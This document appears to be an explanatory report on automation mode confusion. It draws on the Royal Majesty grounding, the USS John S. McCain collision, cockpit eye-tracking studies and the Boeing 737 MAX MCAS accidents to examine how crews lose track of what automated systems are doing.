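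A loose cable caused the error. According to an NTSB (1997) safety letter, the GPS receiver's antenna cable separated about 52 minutes after the ship's departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which calculates a position from the ship's heading and speed instead of from satellite signals. The autopilot used these positions to correct for wind and current. Nobody had programmed it to detect the change of mode, so it kept steering by the estimates, and the wind and sea slowly pushed the ship to the west-southwest. The ship drifted 17 miles off course in the 33 and a half hours between the cable's separation and the grounding, an average of only about half a knot.

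BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, a weaker source than the NTSB, reports that the receiver gave a brief alarm, which went unnoticed, and then showed a small "DR" on its display. A second NTSB letter explains that the receiver's output to other equipment should also have included a message identifying the mode as GPS or dead reckoning.

The officers checked their position, but mostly against information from the same receiver. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how they plotted GPS positions on a chart every hour. The radar display showed the ship within 200 meters of its planned route. At 18:45 on the second day, the chief officer saw a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance at which he expected a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and he took it to be the buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him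 from confirming this by eye, and he didn't tell the master, who had asked about the buoy three times.

Loran-C, a separate navigation system that uses radio stations on land, could have exposed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the grounding, because the positions should have been 14 or 15 miles apart by then if the ship had been drifting steadily.

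After dark, the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, but the second officer took no action. The NTSB included his failure to respond to such cues in the probable cause, along with the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's inadequate training, and deficiencies in the equipment's design and in the procedures for using it. The positions the officers marked on the chart every hour leave little doubt about where they believed the ship was.

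### John S. McCain: which station has the wheel?

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

The crew operated steering and thrust from touchscreens and could transfer either to a different station. While transferring control of thrust, a sailor accidentally transferred steering as well, from the helm to a second station called the lee helm. The helmsman found that his controls did nothing and believed that the ship had lost steering. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* reports that steering was available throughout. The accidental transfer was possible because the crew was operating the system in backup manual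 mode, which removed a safeguard against it.

This counts as mode confusion in the broad sense, because the same movement of the wheel has different effects depending on which station is in control. According to the NTSB findings reproduced by PassageMaker, the lee helmsman also mistakenly slowed only the port engine, which tightened the turn towards the tanker. The bridge team wasn't monitoring how he carried out his orders and did not realize that the throttles no longer matched. As the crew tried to regain control, sailors at a separate steering station at the stern briefly turned the rudders the wrong way.

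Some of the sailors on watch may have brought a mental model from another ship. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* describes an investigation report, which found that several of them had come from a warship with significantly different steering controls and that nobody had compensated for this. The NTSB mainly emphasized training, procedures and the Navy's oversight. The touchscreen error explains why the helmsman thought he had lost steering, but not why the crew was unprepared to work out where control of the steering had gone.

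### How common is it?

Five cases can't show how often mode confusion leads to accidents, and counts depend heavily on how researchers chose their cases. One of the best-known sets of cases comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US partnership of government and industry. *Regarding Pilot Usage of Display Technologies for Improving Awareness*, by Daniels, Ferguson and colleagues, reports that between 2010 and 2014 the team supported a study of 18 events from roughly the previous ten years and identified 12 recurring problems.

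Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that in all 18 events, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path before they lost track of what the aircraft was doing. Other factors included poor understanding of the autopilot, impaired crews, ineffective alerts and faulty data. The events were selected because the crews had lost awareness, so the sample can't show what share of all accidents involves such a loss. It also excludes the many flights on which a pilot looked away and nothing happened.

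The count also depends on how accidents are classified. Mumaw and Billman list Asiana 214 as a loss of airspeed awareness and have a separate category for crews who lost track of the autopilot's state. Asiana could reasonably go in either category, but a researcher who counted only the second would miss one of the clearest mode errors on record. A strict count would also exclude accidents involving a function that the pilots' manuals had omitted, such as Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302.

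Incident reports cover more cases but have a different bias, because pilots can report only the errors they eventually notice, and many of those go unreported. The Strasbourg commission estimated that A320 crews confused the VS and FPA modes, and took some time to notice, about once every 100,000 flying hours. That rate implies about 14 incidents in the 1.4 million hours the worldwide fleet had flown by the end of 1992. The commission warned that reporting channels always underestimate how often these errors happen. The same error was fairly common during training, where instructors were watching.

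The commission also noted that, in an International Civil Aviation Organization database, accident numbers were highest among pilots with 100 to 700 hours on their aircraft type, peaking at about 250 hours. The captain at Strasbourg had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot had 61. The commission cited an estimate by the psychologist René Amalberti that pilots need about 800 hours to learn the limits of their own knowledge of a modern aircraft. These figures fit the idea that wrong mental models are most dangerous when pilots are new to an aircraft. But the accident numbers cover errors of every kind, and calculating accident rates would require knowing how many hours pilots fly at each stage.

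### Does "loss of mode awareness" explain anything?

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to this way of explaining accidents. They argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" replace one label with another without breaking the problem down into anything measurable, that such explanations cannot be proven wrong, and that people apply them far too widely. "Loss of mode awareness" is open to the same criticism. If an investigator concludes that officers had lost mode awareness because their ship ran aground while its receiver was in dead reckoning, and then names this loss as the cause, the only evidence for the cause is the accident it is supposed to explain.

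Hindsight makes the circular reasoning harder to notice. Someone who knows that the *Royal Majesty* ran aground will recognize the lookouts' reports as warnings, but the second officer heard them after more than a day in which every hourly position had agreed with the planned route. The amber needle at Strasbourg stands out in a written account, but the pilots were busy with a difficult turn and the aircraft's configuration. The French commission acknowledged that its understanding of events might differ substantially from what people could have understood at the time.

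The commission also gave a reason why competent people miss such signs. Operators cannot check everything continuously. Between checks, they have to assume that the machine is behaving as their mental model predicts, and the more they trust the machine, the less often they look. An investigator who says that the crew "should have noticed" a sign therefore also has to say what they should have stopped looking at in order to notice it.

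Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are scientific concepts supported by many experiments. They argued that researchers can measure these through behavior, physiological signals and self-reports, and can distinguish them from performance. If they are right, describing a pilot's awareness adds information beyond the fact that he made an error, and the description can turn out to be false.

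In the laboratory, an experimenter can stop a simulation and ask the pilot which mode is active. After an accident, investigators need evidence of what the operator believed other than the accident itself. The *Royal Majesty*'s chart is strong evidence because the officers marked it before anything had gone wrong. The voice recording from Nagoya is also strong evidence, and it shows that the captain knew which mode was active, so the label "lost mode awareness" would be wrong. The Asiana crew's account is weaker because they gave it afterwards. At Strasbourg, the recording doesn't reveal which mode the pilots thought was active.

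Investigators can also partly meet Dekker and Hollnagel's demand for smaller, measurable parts. Mumaw and Billman suggest finding out which step broke down: looking at the indication, becoming aware of it, understanding it, anticipating what would happen, or acting. The NTSB found that none of the pilots on Asiana 214 had noticed HOLD. If they had noticed it but hadn't known that it meant the autothrottle would not protect their speed, a more prominent label would have helped little.

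Investigators can sometimes recommend a remedy without settling which error the crew made. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* records that by 20 February 1992, a month after the Strasbourg crash, the French authorities had warned A320 operators about confusing the two modes. The Commission later recommended showing the selected rate or angle on the main flight display and writing it on the control panel in unambiguous units. A captain who saw 3,300 feet per minute instead of 33 would have had a better chance of catching the error, whether he had mistaken the mode or only the number.

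## Do pilots notice when the flight mode display changes?

Pilots miss a large share of the changes on the flight mode annunciator, and they often fail to act on a new label even when they look at it. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulator studies that used eye trackers to record where pilots looked.

A pilot may not look at the mode label, may look without taking it in, or may read it correctly but not know what the mode will make the aircraft do.

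### A wrong mode in level flight

For *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) had 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, and all flew only the 747-400, according to Mumaw's slides on the experiment, *What’s it doing now?* (2000). The person in the other seat worked with the experimenters. The researchers tracked each pilot's eyes, built about ten awkward events into the flight, and afterwards tested the pilot on how the automation works.

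One of these events concerned vertical navigation, or VNAV, in which the autopilot follows a height profile from the flight management computer. VNAV has several submodes with labels of their own. In VNAV PTH (path), the aircraft starts down by itself when it reaches the top of descent, the point where the calculated descent begins. In VNAV ALT (altitude), it stays level and flies past that point. The test went as follows:

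1. During the cruise, air traffic control changed the aircraft's cruising altitude.
2. The pilot typed the new altitude into the flight management computer.
3. As a side effect, the autopilot went into VNAV ALT, and the annunciator showed the new label.
4. The aircraft flew level, exactly as it would have done in VNAV PTH.
5. To descend on time, the pilot had to take an extra step to restore VNAV PTH before the top of descent.

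Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) report in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label during the cruise and did nothing about it. The remaining seven either never looked at the label or looked while the eye tracker was losing data.

More than half of the failures therefore happened after the pilot had looked at the label. Mumaw and Billman accept that the nine pilots may not have taken in which submode they were in, or may have done so without understanding it. But they add that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. This points towards a gap in knowledge. A pilot who knew what VNAV ALT does but had overlooked it should have been able to work out the cause once the aircraft stayed level,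 because the label was still on the display.

### Labels that were false

The researchers also replaced a correct label on the annunciator three times in each flight with one that made no sense for that phase of the flight, and left the false label there for several minutes. Two of the false labels named a pitch mode and one named an autothrottle mode. The aircraft behaved normally throughout.

Eleven pilots looked at the first false label, and ten looked at each of the other two. A pilot called out the label as wrong in only one of these 31 cases. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots either looked at the label without taking it in or knew too little about the modes to see that it was wrong.

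The result is less damning than it looks, because pilots had good reason to ignore an odd label while the aircraft was climbing as it should, and any who were briefly puzzled may not have said so. The VNAV ALT test is better evidence that looking at the display is not enough, because the label was correct and the consequence was real.

A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that pilots look without noticing. Diez and colleagues (2001) had five Boeing 777 pilots fly a desktop simulator and interrupted them six times to ask what the instruments had been showing. The pilots recalled altitude, airspeed and engine power well but did much worse on the pitch and autothrottle modes, where they could often say that some mode was engaged but not which one. They had particular trouble with VNAV submodes. They tended to have looked 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the indications they recalled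 correctly. Five pilots are too few to establish that difference, but it fits the 747-400 data, in which an average glance at the annunciator lasted 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

### What two pilots look at and what they say

Airlines often train the two pilots of an airliner to call out every mode change so that each knows what the other knows. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tested how well this works. Six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, swapping roles between flights. The 12 flights included 521 mode changes, or about 43 per flight, and eye trackers produced usable data for 418 of them.

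Pilots looked at the annunciator within ten seconds of 47% of these changes, and between ten and twenty seconds after another 13%. They did not look within twenty seconds of the remaining 40%. The flying pilot checked 56% of changes and the monitoring pilot checked 65%.

Call-outs were even rarer. The crews made 146, or 28% of all the mode changes and 35% of those with eye data. Mumaw and colleagues report that only 32 of the 146 came after the pilot had looked at the label. The crews also mentioned 44 other mode changes informally, seven of them after looking.

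The 114 call-outs made without looking at the display undermine the rule's purpose. A pilot who has just pressed a button knows which mode he asked for and can announce it without checking that he got it. The other pilot then hears the expected mode announced as though it had been read from the display. If the autopilot did not engage that mode, or has since switched to another, the call-out passes the first pilot's error to the second.

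The two pilots share a workload and a set of expectations, so they may well look away together. Both could then miss a change more often than the roughly 15% of the time expected if their lapses were independent (0.44 × 0.35). Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that pilots' attention moved together across the main flight instruments. As the flying pilots shifted attention from the primary flight reference to the navigation display, the monitoring pilots did the same instead of compensating. Jarvis suggests that what accident reports call "inadequate" monitoring may be parallel monitoring.

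### Why a pilot would not look

Pilots spend little time looking at the annunciator. In the studies of automatic approaches that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, pilots spent between 2% and 5% of their viewing time on it. The share can rise when modes matter more. In one study of Airbus A320 crews abandoning a landing, a manoeuvre that changes several modes at once, both pilots spent 16% of their viewing time on it.

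SEEV, a mathematical model of attention, helps explain such figures. It predicts where people look from four factors: how conspicuous a thing is, how often they expect it to change, how much effort it takes to look there, and how valuable the information is to them. The proposed explanations for missed mode changes fit these factors, though the experiments support some explanations better than others.

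The labels are inconspicuous. On the 747-400, a mode change replaces one abbreviation with another and puts a green box around it for ten seconds. The button that selects the mode is on a separate panel, which Mumaw lists as a possible reason pilots neglect the label. The label also gives only the mode's name, and NLR's *Visual INTeraction and Human Effectiveness in the Cockpit, II* (2003), the final report of a European project on cockpit eye tracking, notes that this is especially uninformative about the aircraft's future vertical path. These criticisms are plausible, but neither the 747-400 experiment nor the 737 one compared the standard label with a more conspicuous one, so they can't show how many misses the design causes.

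Unexpected changes are somewhat easier to miss. In the 747-400 experiment, the pilots failed to look within twenty seconds of

- 34% of the changes they had made themselves,
- 31% of the automatic changes they probably expected, and
- 40% of the automatic changes they probably did not expect.

The differences are small, and Björklund and colleagues found no significant difference between changes made by pilots and those made by the automation. Surprise can't be the main reason for not looking if pilots skip a third of the changes they commanded. They may skip these because they think they already know what the label says.

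Pilots also judge the mode by watching the aircraft. Huettig and colleagues (1999) found that crews in an Airbus A340 simulator preferred airspeed, altitude and attitude to the annunciator, which received 4.7% of their viewing time. This habit is reasonable because the instruments show whether the aircraft is doing what the pilot wants, and a wrong mode usually soon produces a wrong speed or height. It fails when two modes produce the same motion now but different motions later. In the VNAV ALT test, a pilot could have watched the altimeter throughout the cruise and seen nothing wrong.

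Gaps in knowledge prevent a pilot from understanding a label he reads, and they also give him no reason to look at it. Value is the factor in SEEV that depends on the pilot, and Mumaw and colleagues consider it the most important driver of good monitoring. A pilot who doesn't know that a new cruising altitude can cancel the automatic descent has no particular reason to check the label after typing one in. According to NLR, pilots of modern cockpits have to ask themselves specific questions to know where to look, so their scanning is only as good as their mental model of the automation.

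Gaps in pilots' understanding of the automation are well documented. The tests after the 747-400 flights found them in the more complex modes. When Mauro and colleagues asked 202 airline pilots to explain five automation surprises, the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% across the scenarios and fell as the automation became more complex. Mumaw's slides attribute the gaps partly to how pilots learn. Courses for a new aircraft covered the basics and left the rest to experience, but pilots have no instructor on ordinary flights, and the automation's behaviour can seem inconsistent because the rules behind it are hidden.

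### NASA's crews

Two later experiments at NASA's Langley Research Center, in a simulator resembling a Boeing 787, cast some doubt on the idea that pilots ignore the annunciator. Dill and Young describe the earlier one in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*. Ten crews flew more than 230 approaches, and at least one pilot was looking at the annunciator for about 12% of the flight. The monitoring pilots looked at it every 4.1 seconds on average and the flying pilots every 9.5, mostly in short glances.

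Although the pilots looked at the annunciator often, they looked at it slightly less from five seconds before a mode change to five seconds after it than at other times. Dill and Young conclude that the pilots were probably not seeing the labels change. A pilot who looks back later sees only the new label, and can detect the change only by remembering the old one. The experiment showed no significant effect on safety.

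Dill and Young thought short glances at the annunciator were natural because its information is simple to understand. The words are simple, but their consequences probably are not, since many 747-400 pilots looked at VNAV ALT and flew on.

The later experiment included a failure copied from a 2009 Turkish Airlines accident. At about 1,600 feet on the approach, the radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, began to give a false reading. The automation responded as though the aircraft were landing and held the throttles at idle. The only signs were a small height figure and two new labels on the annunciator, IDLE and ROLLOUT FLARE. None of the 22 pilots had experienced such a failure before.

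*Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State* (Dill, Young and colleagues) reports that eight of the 11 flying pilots looked at the annunciator within five seconds, while five of the monitoring pilots took more than 18 seconds to do so. All the crews eventually disconnected the automation, which was the right response, but several took 30 to 60 seconds. Some crews never mentioned the new modes, although the eye tracker recorded them looking at or near the labels. Instead, they asked questions such as "what just happened?" and "why is it doing that?"

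Two crews show how widely responses varied. In one, the monitoring pilot looked at the annunciator after two seconds and watched it for 11 seconds, and the aircraft stayed fairly steady. In the other, the flying pilot glanced at the annunciator, but the monitoring pilot first looked after 35 seconds, and neither mentioned the modes. The aircraft's nose pitched up and down as the flying pilot fought the automation. Dill and colleagues think the crews flew differently because they looked at the annunciator differently, but one crew of each kind is not enough to establish this.

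The same experiment shows that watching the aircraft's speed does not reliably replace reading its modes. The researchers disconnected the autothrottle and suppressed the warning tone while crews were flying a holding pattern. The slowest crew lost 84 knots in nearly two minutes. During that time, its two pilots looked at the airspeed indicator for more than a second a total of 16 times. Dill and colleagues conclude that looking more often did not necessarily lead to faster recognition, although of the five crews in the holding pattern, the two that looked most often per minute recovered soonest.

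### What an eye tracker cannot show

All these studies assume that a pilot who looks at something is paying attention to it, an assumption that NLR states openly but that may not hold. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot whose eyes are on a display may be working out a complicated instruction on the radio, and they cite Casner and Schooler (2015), who found that pilots' minds sometimes wander while they monitor. People can also miss something in plain sight when concentrating on something else. In a well-known experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), almost half of the viewers who were following one part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it.

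The opposite error is also possible, because people can notice movement and sudden change at the edge of their vision without turning their eyes. The annunciator is at the top of the display that pilots watch most, so they may have noticed some of the mode changes that were counted as missed. But peripheral vision is too coarse for reading small text, so they might have known that something had changed without knowing what.

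Researchers using eye trackers must also decide how long a gaze must rest to count as a look (NLR required 150 milliseconds) and where one instrument ends and the next begins, which is hardest for an area as small as a mode label. Vibration, glare, drooping eyelids and poor calibration degrade the recording. In the 737 experiment, a fifth of the mode changes had no usable eye-tracking data. If crews were busiest at those moments, the true share of missed changes could be higher than 40%, but researchers can't tell from the remaining recordings.

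Eye tracking can therefore show that a pilot looked at the display, but it is poor evidence that the pilot noticed or understood the change. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the best single measure, since a pilot who restores VNAV PTH in time has probably looked, noticed and understood. A pilot's failure to act, however, doesn't show which step went wrong. The 747-400 experiment is more informative than most because it combined eye tracking with the pilots' actions and a test of their knowledge. But the simulator was not stopped during the cruise so that the nine pilots could be asked which mode they were in and what would happen at the top of descent.

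### How often are pilots surprised?

Wiener, and later Hutchins and colleagues, surveyed pilots about whether the automation still surprised them. In *Automation surprise*, a Dutch survey of 200 airline pilots, de Boer and Hurts asked how often this happened. They estimated that each pilot has about three automation surprises a year and that these rarely have serious consequences. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state.

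Three a year is very few compared with the simulator results. If a pilot misses 40% of about 43 mode changes on every flight, he misses about 17 per flight, or roughly 3,400 over 200 flights a year. Either nearly all missed changes are harmless because the new mode does what the pilot expected, or pilots don't recognise or remember many surprises. The first explanation probably accounts for most of the gap, since pilots want most automatic mode changes.

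The surprises in the survey may not all involve modes, either. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) analysed incident reports in which pilots said that the automation had done something unexpected, and included alerts and sudden disconnections as well as unwanted control movements. Surprises from mode confusion presumably happen less than three times a year.

De Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) used a survey to compare two accounts of automation surprise. One measures the individual pilot against what he ought to have known or noticed. The other treats understanding as spread across the crew and their instruments, which the crew has to piece together as events unfold. The survey data fitted the second account well. This result is in tension with the eye-tracking experiments, most of which score each pilot on whether he read a particular label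 in time.

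## What followed when MCAS was left out of the pilots' manuals?

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered airline service in May 2017, had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Pilots in the eye-tracking studies overlooked visible labels, but MCAS had no label, and Boeing had left it out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals and training. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights that crashed, Lion Air 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

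### What MCAS did

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. As a pilot pulls the nose up towards that point, the control column should become steadily harder to pull. Boeing added MCAS to strengthen this effect on the MAX and to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down.

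According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610, MCAS acted only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. The stabilizer can move through about 17 degrees, which the cockpit shows in units on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down. Boeing originally let MCAS move it by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing decided to also use MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed, and raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees.

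The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. Two flight control computers alternated running MCAS from flight to flight, each using the sensor on its own side. If the left sensor read too high while the left computer was running MCAS, the system responded as though the aircraft were close to a stall, whatever the right sensor showed.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. This also reset MCAS, which moved the stabilizer again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later. KNKT explains that this design was based on the assumption that pilots would trim the aircraft all the way back to neutral. Each new movement started from the stabilizer's current position, so a pilot who made only short corrections would find the nose harder to hold up each time.

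MCAS also changed what a familiar control did. On other 737s, pulling the column back interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this interruption whenever MCAS was active. Active MCAS was therefore a mode, since it changed the effect of the same pull, but pilots had never heard of it and could not look it up.

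### Why Boeing left it out

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes the pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Airlines that already flew the previous 737, the Next Generation (NG), would save money if their pilots could move to the MAX without simulator sessions. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, treats "Level B" training, which pilots can complete on a computer, as a design objective for the aircraft. It also describes a plan to downplay MCAS and reports that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for it.

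In March 2016, the month Boeing decided to expand MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He argued that pilots would not notice it and that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA group that set pilot training requirements agreed.

The FAA group deciding what pilots needed to learn did not know that MCAS would also act at low speed. Boeing admitted this in a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department. It also admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the change in November 2016 and had not corrected the group's understanding. Other Boeing employees had told the part of the FAA that was certifying the aircraft itself about the change. The FAA approved Level B training in July 2017, in a report that did not mention MCAS.

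Indonesian regulators also heard about MCAS in April 2017, when Boeing introduced the aircraft's systems to them at its Renton plant, according to KNKT. Lion Air's pilots did not receive such a briefing.

There was a reasonable case for a short manual. The US and Indonesian airworthiness rules that KNKT reproduces forbid manufacturers to include information in the operating procedures that is not directly related to airworthiness or is outside the crew's control. MCAS was supposed to work in the background during manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly. If it failed, Boeing expected the crew to see the stabilizer moving when it shouldn't and follow the existing runaway stabilizer procedure, which ends with switching off the electric trim. On this view, pilots need to recognise the effect but don't need to know which software caused it.

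The same rules require emergency procedures for foreseeable but unusual situations in which quick, precise action would substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe. Whether a false MCAS activation was such a situation depended on how easily pilots would recognise it.

### The response Boeing expected

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, and that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy control forces and carry out the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing told KNKT that it used these assumptions for all its models and that they agreed with FAA guidance.

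In 2012, Boeing tested false MCAS activations with pilots in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabilizer as far and as fast as MCAS would have, and the pilots recovered by pulling on the column. Boeing rated the hazard "major" and kept that rating after it raised the limit on stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It reasoned that a false activation was more severe at high speed, where the limit had barely changed.

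The simulator tests did not reproduce the sensor failure that would cause a false activation. A bad angle-of-attack reading also corrupts the displayed airspeed and altitude and sets off the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Pilots in the simulator did not have to deal with these effects, and they still did not always recognize the problem quickly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic.

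A false MCAS activation also looked different from a runaway stabilizer, the failure it was supposed to resemble. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer by its continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS stopped when the pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds after he released them. The 737 also has an older function, speed trim, that automatically moves the stabilizer during ordinary climbs, so a pilot who sees the trim wheel turning after takeoff has little reason to think anything is wrong.

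### The flight that landed

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX because the captain's speed and altitude displays had been failing. The replacement read 21 degrees too high. The required installation test should have revealed the error, but KNKT could not establish that the engineer had done it properly, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

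The aircraft left for Jakarta as flight 043 at about 21:20, Jakarta time. The stick shaker started just after takeoff, and at about 400 feet the captain saw a warning that the two airspeed displays disagreed. He handed control to the first officer, compared the displays with the standby instrument, and worked out that his own was wrong. As he looked down for the checklist, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told him the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain told him to trim.

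At 21:25:46 the captain made an urgency call. He noticed that each time the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down again a few seconds later. After the third time, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that the stabilizer was running away and switched off its electric motor at 21:28:08. A few minutes later he switched it back on, the nose-down movement returned almost at once, and he switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta at 22:56, with the stick shaker still going after about 96 minutes.

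This flight is good evidence for Boeing's reasoning. The crew had never heard of MCAS, treated its effect as a runaway stabilizer, and saved the aircraft. But this took them some minutes, and they had a third pilot watching. The captain also handed over the controls, which let him notice a pattern that the pilot struggling with them might have missed.

But the captain did not learn what had happened. In his report to the airline, he wrote that the speed trim system had been "running to the wrong direction", probably because of the airspeed error. Speed trim was the only function he knew of that moved the stabilizer in manual flight, so he attributed the movement to it. He told the engineers about the speed and altitude disagreements but not about the stick shaker or switching off the trim motor. KNKT found that repairing the reported faults would have required the tasks for an angle-of-attack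 disagreement. The aircraft had not displayed that fault, and it flew again the next morning.

### The flight that did not

Flight 610 lasted about 11 minutes. KNKT reconstructed it from the flight data and cockpit voice recorders. The times are again those in Jakarta.

- **06:20.** The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted. The first officer called out the airspeed disagreement and asked whether the captain wanted to return. The captain did not answer.
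- **06:21.** The altitude displays disagreed too. The captain called for the memorised actions for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond. He told the controller they had a flight control problem.
- **06:22.** The flaps reached the fully up position and the stabilizer moved nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed back and called for the flaps to go out again. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.
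- **06:23 to 06:24.** With the flaps out, MCAS could not act. The first officer searched the handbook and said that he could not find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The flaps then began to retract again, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of it.
- **06:25.** The flaps were fully up at 06:25:27 and MCAS resumed. The first officer had now found the checklist and began to read it aloud.
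- **06:25 to 06:30.** MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes. Each time the crew trimmed it back, mostly on the captain's switches. The first officer went on reading, answered the controller, and at 06:28 asked a flight attendant to fetch an engineer who was on board.
- **06:30:48.** The captain asked the first officer to take over. He did not tell him that the aircraft needed constant nose-up trim.
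- **06:31.** In the next minute MCAS moved the stabilizer for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed back for about ten. The setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to the controller, answered that it was okay. The recordings end at 06:31:54 and 06:31:55.

Near the end of the flight, the first officer was pulling on the column with a force of 93 pounds. The rules for certification tests allow a manufacturer to require at most 75 pounds from a pilot using both hands for a short time.

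For five minutes, the captain did most of what Boeing had assumed a pilot would do. He noticed the control forces and trimmed to relieve them, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. But he never treated the failure as a runaway stabilizer. His corrections may have hidden the problem from the first officer, who was reading the handbook and did not feel the forces. KNKT could not determine why the captain said nothing. He may not have realised how much he was trimming, may have been too busy to mention it, or may have thought the first officer would see the need to trim for himself.

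KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, and found that the crew were unaware of the function and its effects because the manuals left it out. It also found poor coordination between the pilots, whose training records contained earlier warnings, including several about the first officer's aircraft handling and awareness. The airline had put the aircraft back into service after an incomplete report.

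### What would the missing page have changed?

MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so it stopped when the captain extended them at 06:22. Had the crew known this, they could have left the flaps out and landed. Because they didn't, retracting the flaps was to them a routine step after takeoff.

Knowing about MCAS could also have helped the night before. If the captain of flight 043 had known that a bad angle-of-attack reading triggered a nose-down movement, he could have connected the movement with the sensor the engineer had just replaced. He would then have had reason to report the stick shaker and the stabilizer movement as symptoms of a fault in that sensor. He left the stick shaker out of his report because he believed it was only a result of the airspeed and altitude faults.

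A description of MCAS in the manual might still have done little to help a pilot who had read it a year earlier and was now dealing with a shaking control column, false airspeed readings and questions from a controller. Neither crew could see which input was wrong. The previous 737 showed an AOA DISAGREE message when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than ten degrees for ten seconds. Boeing intended the alert to be standard on the MAX too, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

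Lion Air had not bought the display. Its pilots did not know that the aircraft had MCAS, and they had reason to count on an alert that was not working. KNKT points out that pilots trained on earlier 737s would have known the message but not that it could no longer appear. Its absence would have suggested to them that the sensors agreed. Boeing argues that the alert only supplied supplementary information and that its checklist required no action. The checklist did not require any, but on flight 043 the message would have shown the engineers where to look.

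### Ethiopian 302: a crew that had been warned

On 6 November 2018, a week after the Lion Air accident, Boeing sent operators a bulletin describing how a false angle-of-attack reading could move the stabilizer nose-down. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews to use a revised runaway-stabilizer procedure under certain conditions (FAA, 2020). Neither document named MCAS, but Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later. From then on, MAX pilots had access to a description of the failure and an instruction for dealing with it.

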